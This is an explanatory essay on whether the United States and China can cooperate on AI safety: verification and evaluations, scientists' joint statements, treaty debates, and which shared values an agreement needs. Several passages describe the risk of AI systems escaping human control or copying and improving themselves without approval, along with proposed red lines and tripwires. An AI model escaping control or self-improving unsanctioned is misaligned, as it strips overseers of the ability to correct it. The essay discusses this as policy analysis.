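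Protocols are the safest area for rival states to cooperate on because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification is fairly safe because the parties can limit it to a claim they have made in advance, such as how much compute a training run used. Developing verification methods together could still expose details of each side's chips, and a partner might hide a flaw that would let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying people who find such flaws.

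Sharing evaluations can reveal sensitive information. Testers look for a model's most dangerous capabilities using techniques that draw out its best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to make its own models more capable. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons also contains knowledge about those weapons.

Siddiqui and colleagues want governments to discuss tests for dangerous capabilities, but Bucknall and colleagues, whose study shares an author with the first, consider evaluations one of the harder areas for cooperation. Governments could still agree on which capabilities to test for and what result should stop a release, while keeping the tests themselves secret. However, neither government could then tell whether the other's tests were any good.

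These ratings are expert judgements that cover only the risks of cooperating, so protocols may score well partly because they achieve little on their own. But a fair estimate of the risk should count only what cooperation between governments would add to existing exchanges. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and kept that position in their later data.

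### Why agreement among scientists is not enough

Scientists from the two countries have found common ground on the hardest issue in the table. Leading Chinese and Western researchers have repeatedly signed joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in October 2023. In the first, they warned of a "serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether" (CHAI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance (Silicon UK, *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*, 2024).

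Later that year, in Venice, the group turned the red lines into proposals for governments, which Gardels reprints in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross the lines. An international body would ensure that states adopted minimum measures, including the registration of models and "tripwires" that trigger action when a model becomes too capable. Independent funds for research on safety and verification would grow to equal a third of spending on AI research and development. A fourth meeting, in Shanghai in 2025, again called for red lines.

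The fifth IDAIS meeting, in London in 2026, focused on misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that non-state groups with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments to recognise a common threat and coordinate against it.

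These statements are evidence against the idea that loss of control is an American worry that China would only pretend to share. But the signatories do not speak for their governments. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists most of them under posts at universities and research institutes. People who accept an invitation to such a meeting are also probably more worried than their colleagues. Most importantly, the signatories would not have to carry out what they propose. A government that adopted the red line on self-improvement would have to enforce it against companies that it relies on for growth and military strength.

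Governments are sometimes more cautious about making international AI commitments than companies in their own countries. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' safety pledges at the 2024 Seoul summit, but China did not join the governments' joint statement.

Scientists may still change what governments want. *Special Edition*, a newsletter's account of the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that Zheng Nanning warned there that self-improving AI could escape control. Zheng had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April. Gardels compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. They helped prepare several arms-control treaties, and their advice mattered because governments came to want those treaties.

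### The arguments for and against a deal

People who agree that the United States and China share an interest in controlling AI still disagree about whether to negotiate over it. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to start talks immediately on loss of control, including ways to slow the most advanced AI development. It argues that such talks require self-interest, not trust. The Chinese Communist Party's core interest is to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten that. The party probably believes it can manage Chinese laboratories, so it has most to fear from an American company that rushes out a dangerous model.

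The think tank proposed five results for the September talks:

- an emergency line for AI safety
- a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", as distinct from commercial competition
- a working group on pacing development
- a commitment to publish research on keeping AI aligned with human intentions and under control
- a joint statement by the two presidents

It adds that the United States might gain from publishing safety research even if China did not, because the research would make Chinese models less likely to escape control. Its account of Chinese motives is the weak point in the case, because it is based on the party's general behaviour and a few public statements.

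The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms, and so accepts much of what the Center for American Progress proposes. It opposes binding limits because its author expects them to restrain whoever obeys them while a cheat moves ahead, as in Japan's withdrawal from naval limits in 1934 and the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. The author also argues that a laboratory obeying an AI treaty would look just like one violating it. In terms of the threshold formula, being cheated would harm the honest side so much that almost no level of trust would be enough, unless inspectors could detect cheating early.

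In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject even the premise that China wants limits for safety's sake. They argue that it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party let Chinese companies ignore it. China is also behind in the most advanced models and in hardware, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They point out that a Chinese state-sponsored group used an Anthropic product for largely automated espionage in the same year that China's premier proposed a global organisation for AI. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud services and expertise.

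The argument about relative gains is sound but limited. A state that is behind has more reason to race, as Roussel and colleagues' model also implied. But Dodge and Hochberg offer no direct evidence that China plans to break an AI agreement, and their case against verification also counts against their own policy. They say that computing hours cannot be inspected or capped, yet they want the United States to control access to chips and cloud computing. The leaks they describe, such as Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services, would weaken export controls as well as a treaty. They do consider controlling the spread of the most advanced AI "incredibly important", so they share the fear that it will spread and disagree only about how to control it.

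Proposals like theirs help explain why many in China suspect that talk of safety is a way to contain their country. The United States already limits China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that this would continue, according to Rediff. CCTV expressed the same suspicion when it demanded a distinction between security threats and "merely technological competition". But American rules on releasing models have, at least for a time, restricted American companies more than Chinese ones. The Center for American Progress notes that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models for weeks, while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its framework for advanced AI.

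More speeches would not settle these disputes, because honest and dishonest governments would both make them. A verification trial in which each side hid some training runs for the other's inspectors to find would be more informative. If the inspectors found nearly all of the runs, R Street would lose its main reason for refusing binding limits. If they missed most of them, its advice to hold talks without signing binding limits would look sound.

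Evidence about China's intentions would have to come from restraint that puts China at a disadvantage. For example, the Chinese government might block the release of a popular open-weight model on safety grounds, without asking for anything in return. That would be hard to explain if China only wanted to slow the Americans down. Proof of a secret project that broke a limit China had accepted would support Dodge and Hochberg.

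China could similarly test American intentions by watching whether the United States accepts limits that bind its own leading companies. If the United States restricted its demands to Chinese models, or demanded more whenever China complied, China would be justified in suspecting containment. The Center for American Progress's hopes would gain support if an American briefing on the Hugging Face attack led Chinese officials to share details of comparable failures, and would lose support if repeated meetings produced only general statements.

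### Access and a voice for other countries

Most governments would suffer from a loss of control as much as the United States or China would, but many are more immediately concerned with capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, computing power and institutions needed to use and govern AI. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the United Nations received before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A proposal that offered these governments only restrictions would therefore leave out what they most want.

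Access has to be dependable as well as cheap. When Anthropic's models were withdrawn, a hospital or tax office abroad that relied on them would have learned that an order from the US government could shut off a service overnight. At the Geneva meeting, the UN Secretary-General called for locked-in access for developing countries. The leading states could grant some of this without giving up much, because a country can use a model through a supervised online service without holding its weights.

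Giving other states a say in the rules is harder, since the leading states would have to give up some control. Tanner and colleagues report that several participants in a July discussion among AI policy specialists saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. The meeting's mandate provides for only one more session, in 2027. Meanwhile, the United States and China are each gathering partners. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and rare minerals, has 24 signatories. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, joined Pax Silica in June.

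Competition for partners gives smaller states some bargaining power, but it can also work against safety. Chinese companies let anyone download their open-weight models for free, which gives poorer countries access that no foreign government can easily withdraw, but also gives criminals and terrorists the same access. If the United States and China agreed to restrict the most capable open-weight models, they would serve a shared interest but take away what many other countries value most.

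## Deciding which values an agreement must rest on

Governments that share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe have reason to keep an agreement only while it serves that interest. A shared value could keep them in the agreement for longer. A shared value is a standard of right conduct or worth that each party accepts as a reason to act, even against its immediate advantage. Debates about values and AI often confuse the values that parties to an agreement must share with the values that developers should give an AGI. Governments can limit AGI together while sharing far fewer values than an AGI would need.

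### Values for governments and values for machines

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) sets out the choices involved in deciding what should guide an AI's behavior. An AI could follow a person's instructions, but literal obedience can be disastrous, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold. It could do what the person intends, but people sometimes intend harm. Gabriel prefers AI that takes direction from people within the limits of widely endorsed moral principles. Somebody then has to choose those principles, which might give priority to the worst-off, describe how a compassionate and wise person would act, or put human relationships first, as the African tradition of Ubuntu does. A full set would also have to cover animals and people not yet born.

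Two governments could agree to cap the size of training runs and leave nearly all questions about values open. They would have to agree that losing control of a superintelligence would be terrible, that a party should keep its promises, and that it should report honestly. A Catholic, a Marxist and a Confucian could all comply with the cap while disagreeing about what an AI should tell a dying patient.

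The question of which values to give the machine arises again if the agreement allows anybody to build an AGI, and above all if the parties build one together. A pause would postpone the choice, but might not keep all the options open. Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and then load whatever values people choose. Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for results, resembles moral theories that tell people to maximise a good such as happiness. It may be harder to make such a system respect rights, which forbid certain acts whatever the benefit. The training methods that developers adopt now could therefore favour some moralities over others before any government has discussed which values to choose.

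### Four ways to agree

The most demanding kind of agreement is on the same values for the same reasons. Governments that waited for this would never reach an agreement on AGI. The philosopher John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, argues that free people will always hold conflicting views about the meaning and purpose of life, and that a state could unite them behind a single religion or moral philosophy only by oppression. Gabriel adds that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reason, so building it into AI would impose it on people who reject it.

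Rawls's alternative is an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles but justify them from different moral or religious views. He imagines three groups of citizens who support the same basic liberties, each for its own moral reasons. One belongs to a faith that teaches toleration, one follows a liberal philosopher such as Kant or Mill, and one has no wider doctrine but thinks these liberties normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

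Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each side keeps because breaking it is not currently in its interest. His example is a treaty between two hostile states, each of which would pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions changed. To tell the two apart, he asks whether a group would still support the principle if that group became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test. Both believed that rulers should suppress heresy, so each would have tolerated the other only until it had the power to suppress it.

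Most of the bargains that rival states might strike over AI would fail too. Suppose the United States and China agreed to hold back, and one of them then found a way to build a controllable superintelligence well before the other. If self-interest had been its only reason for staying in the agreement, it might now leave. AI can shift the balance of power faster than most technologies, so this weakness matters more for an AGI agreement than for an ordinary treaty.

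*Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* disputes Rawls's low opinion of self-interest. It uses formal models of democracy to argue that self-interested citizens can keep a democratic bargain going even when power changes hands. Those citizens belong to one state and expect to go on living together. Rival governments also deal with each other repeatedly, but the threat of retaliation that deters them from cheating weakens as AGI approaches, as the RAND model of repeated choices implied. Self-interest might therefore sustain an agreement for years and then fail to do so in the final months before AGI, when the parties would need the agreement most.

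Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, extended his theory to international relations. He asks what rules the representatives of different peoples would accept behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing how large or strong their own people were. He arrives at eight principles:

- respect for each people's independence
- the keeping of treaties
- equality among the parties to agreements
- non-intervention
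- war only in self-defence
- respect for human rights
- limits on how peoples fight wars
- help for societies too burdened to govern themselves decently

Rawls thinks that some non-liberal peoples could accept these principles too. His example of what he calls a "decent" people is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country where only Muslims can hold high office but the government tolerates other religions, consults every group and leaves its neighbours alone. If liberal and decent peoples see each other deliberately following the principles over a long period, he expects them to develop trust and come to value the principles for their own sake. He compares this with religious toleration, which people accepted reluctantly at first. If he is right, the parties to a treaty based on interests could come to share some values that they didn't share at the start.

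That hope applies only to some states, because Rawls's consensus leaves out "outlaw states", which refuse to follow the rules, and his liberal peoples have no wish to dominate others. An AGI agreement has to include whichever governments control the chips and developers, whether or not they meet his standard. Rawls also held that agreement on principles is worthless without agreed rules for judging evidence. Two governments could sincerely condemn dangerous training runs and still disagree about whether a particular run was dangerous.

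In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) starts from particular rules and cases instead. He observed that judges who disagree about justice still decide cases together by settling on a result and a narrow reason for it. People can accept a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, and agree that a driver named Jones broke it, without any theory of criminal punishment. They can agree to protect an endangered species whether they feel a duty to nature, want a stable ecosystem, or hope to find new medicines. Sunstein calls these incompletely theorized agreements. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) writes that when people cannot agree on an abstract principle, they move to something more specific.

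Governments could agree that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon without an order from a person, and none would have to defend its reason to the others. One might agree out of respect for human dignity, another from fear of accidents, and a third to keep its ruling party in command of the army.

The different reasons may matter later, when technology creates a case the rule does not cover. Suppose an AI does not launch the weapon but selects all the information the officer sees. A government that fears accidents might accept this if the AI is accurate, while one that cares about dignity might object that the officer no longer really decides. Judges have to settle such a case and can bind the people before them, but rival governments have no common court with that power unless they create one.

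People can also agree on a broad principle while disagreeing about how to apply it. Sunstein notes that everyone condemns murder, but not everyone thinks abortion is murder. Legislators use this kind of agreement when they require regulation to be "reasonable" and leave officials to work out what that means. The officials may never have agreed to the principle. A treaty against "unsafe" AI would likewise give much of the power to whoever later defined "unsafe".

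The fourth approach is to agree on a fair procedure for choosing principles, and Gabriel considers three. One starts from human rights, which he thinks may already command a global overlapping consensus. Another uses Rawls's veil of ignorance to work out what principles people would choose for AI if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. He expects them to want AI to be safe and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he expects them to value human control and to oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The third is democratic discussion and voting, which can make a principle legitimate because people have actually endorsed it. But mathematicians have shown that any method of combining individual rankings violates some mild condition of reasonableness, and somebody would still have to decide whether individuals or states should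 vote.

A fair procedure suits AI because no government can be sure who will lead in AI in ten years. This uncertainty works a little like a veil of ignorance, since a state that might fall behind has reason to want inspections that would also protect the weaker side. The uncertainty is limited, though, because the United States knows it has most of the computing power today. The procedures also assume some values. Gabriel begins from the premise that people are free and equal, and a government that rejects this premise could reject whatever follows from it.

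### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

Governments with deeply opposed moralities agreed on a list of principles in 1948, when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The committee that prepared it included Eleanor Roosevelt of the United States, René Cassin of France, Chang Peng-chun of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon. UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, also ran a worldwide survey about what human rights rest on. Jacques Havet, who coordinated the survey, wrote that the replies reflected "nearly all ideological approaches". UNESCO published many of them in *Human Rights* (1949), with essays on subjects such as cultural diversity and the position of dependent peoples.

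The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain supported the survey. V. Bradley Lewis of the Catholic University of America recounts that when someone asked Maritain how people with such different beliefs had agreed on the rights, he answered that they could agree "provided no one asks us why". Each supporter had reasons, but the list did not depend on any one set of them.

Historians disagree about how much Maritain influenced the Declaration. *Jacques Maritain and Freedom of Conscience* counts him among those who inspired it, while Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, describes his role in the drafting as marginal. If his role was marginal, his remark is better evidence of how philosophers agreed than of how diplomats did, because diplomats had to consider what each article would require of their own governments.

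Some of those governments would not endorse the result. According to Abhipedia, an Indian exam-preparation site, 48 of the UN's 58 members supported the Declaration. The Soviet Union, five other communist members, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained out of concern that its moral appeal would undermine their own laws. A government that objected to what the rights would forbid could not be reassured by leaving out why people have them.

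The disagreement grew when states tried to turn the Declaration into binding law. It took them until 1966 to adopt two covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic and social rights. Abhipedia attributes the split to Cold War rivalry and the arrival of newly independent members. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that agreement on abstract phrases makes it possible to write a constitution, but people living under it also need agreement on particular practices. The Declaration supplied mainly abstract phrases, which may help explain the delay. An AGI agreement would need particular practices almost at once, because inspectors can only check whether a laboratory has met specific requirements.

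Rawls sorted the Declaration's articles in a way that treaty drafters could copy. He thought Articles 3 to 18, which include the right to life and the ban on torture, mostly state human rights proper. He read Article 1, on everyone's equal dignity, as a liberal aspiration, and thought the rights to social security and equal pay presupposed particular institutions. His own short list of urgent rights includes freedom from slavery, security of ethnic groups from mass murder, and liberty of conscience, though not equal liberty for every religion. *Overlapping Consensus View of Human Rights* (2022) argues that such a core can fit like a module into every acceptable doctrine. This claim depends heavily on what counts as acceptable, since a doctrine that could not accommodate the core might be excluded.

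### Could an agreement leave human rights out?

Some governments would reject even a short list of rights. In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, the Hungarian law scholar Judit Bayer (2025) therefore recommends that an AI treaty include only values that all states embrace, which would exclude human rights. States disagree about liberal government and about whether public welfare or corporate interests should come first, and she argues that a treaty that took sides would lose members. But an AI that escaped control would threaten every state, as an alien invasion would. She proposes a treaty organisation of governments and companies that would oversee AGI development, set basic safety requirements and respond to crises. Members could later add optional agreements on other goals.

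As evidence, Bayer points out that international bodies that avoid discussing values, such as the engineering association IEEE, tend to cooperate better. But IEEE works on technical standards, and most manufacturers gain when their devices can connect to each other. Its members may cooperate well because the subject is easy to agree on. Under a cap on AGI, states would have to give up a possible advantage, and avoiding the word "rights" would not reduce that sacrifice.

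Bayer's treaty also depends on values. She concedes that preventing a catastrophe presupposes that human life and civilisation have value, and that a company might accept a small risk of extinction in return for a likely profit. She also wants governments to have a veto over "basic ethical standards". Companies that provide the software connections that let advanced AI reach other systems would have to sign up to these standards. Somebody would have to write the standards, so the argument about values would move from the treaty conference to the new organisation.

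The opposing view is that an agreement without human rights would protect governments from their people. One premise is that a government's power at home has moral limits. Rawls holds that a people's independence does not shield it from condemnation for violating human rights. Gabriel similarly denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. Another premise is that AI safety rules can give officials new powers over citizens. Under Bayer's scheme, authorities could suspend the access of anyone who broke the rules. A repressive government could declare an opposition group's software unsafe and cut off the group's access. Bayer recognises that states might use this control for other purposes, and suggests that regional agreements could stop them. However, the governments most likely to abuse the power would have the least reason to join such agreements.

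Bayer's side can reply that repressive governments already monitor and silence their citizens. If a human rights clause kept such a government out of the treaty, its people would be no freer, and everyone would still face the danger of runaway AI. This reply works unless the treaty gives the government tools or international recognition that make repression easier.

How much protection a treaty needs therefore depends on the powers it creates. Inspectors who check the size of training runs at a few large data centres learn little about ordinary people. A worldwide register of who may connect advanced AI to other systems could reveal much more about people and give governments more control over them. Drafters could protect citizens without asking every state to endorse liberal democracy. One clause could restrict the use of monitoring powers to enforcing the treaty, and another could preserve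 the human rights obligations that each party has already accepted. If a government refused even these limits, the others would have reason to ask whether it planned to use the powers for other purposes.

In a trust dilemma, mutual doubt is enough to prevent an agreement. Bayer therefore goes too far in her closing warning that if nations cannot trust each other enough to sign even her minimal treaty, it is a sign that some plan to use autonomous AI against their adversaries.

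### Three words that can hide a disagreement

Even a short treaty would probably contain words that governments understand differently. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review in which Jobin and colleagues found convergence on five principles across 84 AI ethics documents, including transparency, fairness and responsibility. They also found substantial disagreement about what the principles meant and whom they bound. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and much of Latin America had little representation.

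"Human control" could mean that a person approves every decision, that a person can interrupt the machine, or only that people choose its goals. The unwritten promise about military decisions that Bessent reported after Trump met Xi in November 2026 does not specify which. Gabriel suggests two reasons for wanting human control: safety and people's freedom to direct their own lives. For now, both support keeping people in charge, so governments could reach an overlapping consensus on the phrase. If AI became more reliable than human officials, someone who cared only about safety might hand over control, but someone who cared about freedom would not. A specific rule, such as requiring an identified officer to order any nuclear launch, would avoid that dispute for longer than the phrase alone.

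"Fairness" is harder to replace with a specific rule, because every number in the rule favours somebody. Gabriel distinguishes fair processes from fair outcomes. A freeze on computing power would apply the same process to everyone but preserve the American lead. An equal allowance for each country would take most from the states with the most computing power. A poor country might gain nothing from either unless the leading states shared the benefits of AI. It helps to use a fair procedure, in which negotiators could choose a formula for adjusting the limits before they know which states will lead when it takes effect. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls expects peoples who start as equals to accept that some members will contribute more and receive more. A formula could reflect this, but a state that felt sure of staying ahead would have little reason to accept one that reduced its share.

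One government may use "sovereignty" to mean that foreign inspectors cannot enter its laboratories. Another may mean that a foreign company or AI agent cannot shut down its hospitals. These demands conflict if inspections are the only way to find an agent that could shut down a hospital. A repressive government may use the word to claim a right to treat its citizens as it pleases. Rawls notes that sovereignty has no longer included that right, or an unlimited right to wage war, since the Second World War. His principles also make peoples equal parties to the agreements that bind them. On that view, a state that consents to inspections is exercising its sovereignty. A treaty would still need to specify the sites, the notice that inspectors must give and the information they may see. Governments could agree on those details without agreeing on a theory of sovereignty.

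Negotiators can test any such word by writing down a few difficult cases and asking each delegation separately whether the proposed text would allow them. If the answers differ, the parties have not yet agreed on a rule, even if they all accept the word. Surveys can show whether the public in different countries shares a value, but they cannot replace this exercise, because respondents may also attach different meanings to the same word.

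### What an agreement cannot avoid settling

An agreement can leave most moral questions open, but it has to settle four matters:

- What the parties forbid. The text should name acts or measurable limits, such as a training run above a certain size, so that parties with different reasons can still recognise the same breach.
- Who decides doubtful cases. New technology will raise questions that the drafters did not foresee, and whoever answers them will in effect write part of the agreement. The parties must choose those people and their voting rules.
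- Who benefits. States that give up the chance to build AGI, or never had one, will ask what they receive in return. A promise of fairness does not tell them whether they will get money, access to AI or a share in decisions.
- How later generations can revise the rules. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal and that people today may be making similar mistakes, so he warns against tying AI too closely to present morality. But if a party can easily change the rules to suit itself, the others have little reason to rely on them. Technical limits could be easy to update at regular reviews, while the central prohibitions required much wider consent to change. The parties could also forbid anyone to build an advanced AI whose values people cannot later correct. That would leave the choice of a machine's values open to people who are not yet born.

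## Measuring which values people and governments share

A narrow AGI agreement could rest on the beliefs that losing control of a superintelligence would be terrible and that parties should keep their promises and report honestly. The largest comparisons of values addressed other questions, so their results bear on these beliefs only indirectly. Some examined what societies praise or what people tell interviewers, while others examined what people choose when two values conflict or what organisations write in official texts. Agreement tends to look widest when nobody has to choose between values.

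### What societies praise

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of cooperation described by game theory. The theory predicts that every society will approve of seven ways of solving these problems: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property. A society that condemned any of these would be evidence against the theory.

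To look for such a society, they used ethnographies, the accounts anthropologists write after living among a people. Their sample covered 60 societies, including the Maasai, the Hopi and Korea, with at least 1,200 pages of material on each. A search for passages on morality produced 3,460 paragraphs, and coders recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 judgements, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly because it showed he was not afraid of others. Seven other passages showed that the Chuukese valued respect for property.

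Coders found approval of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies, helping family in 47, helping the group in 44, and reciprocity in 43, but fair division in only 9. A society missing from one of these counts may still have held the value, because the anthropologists who studied it may never have written about it.

The near-perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made a positive result easy to get. They also recorded only whether a society approved of a behaviour, not how strongly, so Curry and colleagues could not test their impression that some societies put family before group and others do the reverse.

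The coding results show how hard fairness is to define. Three coders worked from a written codebook, but two looked for sharing that settled or prevented a dispute, while the third at first counted sharing of any kind. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement on fairness was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most negotiators who put "fair" into a treaty don't have a written codebook.

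In a published comment on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that morality covers more than cooperation. He expects that people anywhere would condemn someone who walked up and punched a stranger, and he thinks babies already dislike such acts. If he is right, a rule against unprovoked harm may have broader support than several of the seven values.

The main weakness for rival states is that the values may apply only within a group. The codebook lists going to war to defend one's group as an example of helping it, and defines respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". An official who won an AI race for his country could claim to be both loyal and brave. Reciprocity is more useful to an agreement because it includes fulfilling contracts and making amends for cheating. It also includes revenge, so a state that broke a shared rule should expect retaliation.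 Honesty was not among the seven values, and Curry and colleagues leave truth-telling to later research.

### What people tell interviewers

Unlike ethnographers, who describe a people as a whole, pollsters ask individuals about their own values. Since 1981, the social scientists who run the World Values Survey have asked samples of the public in dozens of countries the same questions. They ask how important family, work and religion are, whether respondents trust most people, and whether they would fight for their country. Repeating the questions every few years also shows whether values are changing.

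The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the answers to place countries on a map with two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from concern with physical and economic security to concern with self-expression and taking part in decisions. Countries with a similar religious history tend to lie close together, so Protestant and Confucian countries form separate groups. Curry and colleagues also find agreement in the survey, citing answers from more than 65 societies as evidence that people widely approve of helping their family.

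Many of the questions let people approve of everything, because someone who calls family very important can say the same about work. A few make people choose, for example between protecting the environment and economic growth, and these are a better model for questions about AGI. A survey could ask whether people would accept slower growth in return for a lower risk of losing control of AI. The question about trust is also hard to interpret, because one respondent may take "most people" to mean neighbours and colleagues, while another thinks of all humanity. A high score therefore does not show that a country's people would trust a rival power.

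### What people choose when values conflict

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) had visitors to their website choose whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing somebody. Visitors made 39.61 million decisions in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine features, including how many people were in danger, how old they were, and whether they were crossing the road legally. Because software combined these features largely at random, the researchers could estimate how much each influenced the choice.

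Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Being young instead of old raised a character's chance of being spared by 49 percentage points. Among the nearly half a million participants who also answered questions about themselves, age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices and never reversed a preference.

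Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 participants and let an algorithm group them by the pattern of their answers. It found three clusters:

- a Western one, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern one, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern one, with Latin America, France and some territories with French ties

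Participants in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Those in the Southern cluster had a stronger preference than others for sparing women and physically fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the project's published scores to check the behaviour of robots that run on language models. It gives these figures for four countries, on a scale where 0 is the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 is the strongest:

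| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Sparing people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that Japanese participants had the weakest preference of the 117 for saving the larger group, not that they didn't care how many people died. The Chinese and American scores are far apart on numbers and age, but close on status. These gaps would matter a great deal to anyone choosing an AGI's values, but much less to governments negotiating a limit on building one.

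The participants were not typical of their countries. They chose to visit the site, and Awad and colleagues describe them as close to the internet-connected, technically minded part of the population. The number per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. The researchers take some reassurance from how the results fit other evidence. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States in the World Values Survey, the more its participants' choices tended to differ too. The correlation was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match, so culture explains only part of the pattern.

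*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises a more basic objection, that people's preferences alone can't establish what is right. It notes that the experiment left out race, although a truthful record of public preferences would include racial prejudice. Governments already set some preferences aside. In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled that self-driving cars must not choose between victims by age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data. Awad and colleagues don't argue that the commission should have followed the public, but they warn that it will have to explain its decision when a car kills a child. Public preferences are likewise best used in an international agreement as evidence of what people will accept and what someone will have to justify to them.

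### What official texts endorse

Governments and companies have published hundreds of statements of principle on AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), the review that Gabriel drew on, counted how many of 84 such statements mentioned each principle. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency came closest with 73, followed by fairness with 68, avoiding harm and responsibility with 60 each, and privacy with 47. Dignity appeared in only 13 and solidarity in 6. The review grouped the principles under eleven headings, none of which was human control over AI.

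The documents agree on transparency in general but much less on what it requires. Some called for developers to disclose their source code, while others called for them to disclose a system's limits, how it uses data, or who is responsible for it. Data protection offices and non-profit groups were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. A developer could therefore endorse transparency by publishing an explanation of how its model works and still refuse an inspection.

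American organisations issued 20 of the documents and British organisations 14. None came from a Chinese issuer, partly because of timing. RealKM (2019), a knowledge management website, notes that a group of leading Chinese institutes and companies published the Beijing AI Principles after the analysis was complete, and that the principles appear consistent with the eleven headings. It adds that the search may have favoured documents in English.

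*Worldwide AI Ethics*, by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, later compared 200 documents and identified at least 17 recurring principles. This larger sample was still geographically unbalanced. According to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*, most of the texts came from Western Europe, North America and Asia, with few from South America, Africa or Oceania. Privacy, transparency and accountability were prominent, but truthfulness got little attention. Most documents neither explained how to put their principles into practice nor called for binding law.

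Counting documents also gives the most weight to whoever writes the most. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) compares 13 texts from major international bodies, eight of them issued by EU bodies. A principle could appear in most of these texts even if only EU bodies endorsed it.

*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) uses a sample chosen to correct this. It analyses 327 documents from the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Pacific trade forum APEC, and the G20 group of large economies. A language model did the first round of coding, and researchers then checked the quotations by hand. All four bodies prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality, climate policy and international cooperation.

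The four bodies often pursue the same goal by different means. To reduce bias in AI, APEC tries out rules on a small scale, while the African Union wants training data that reflects African identities. Turobov and colleagues argue that such approaches can achieve similar results, so countries can work together without identical laws. This is plausible for consumer products. Different approaches would work less well for a cap on training runs, because each party would need evidence from the other that it could compare with its own. Bodies that share a theme can also have conflicting policies. The African Union claims sovereignty over data to prevent "digital colonialism", while APEC promotes the flow of data across borders. The ten themes are also topics rather than values, and they include neither safety nor human control.

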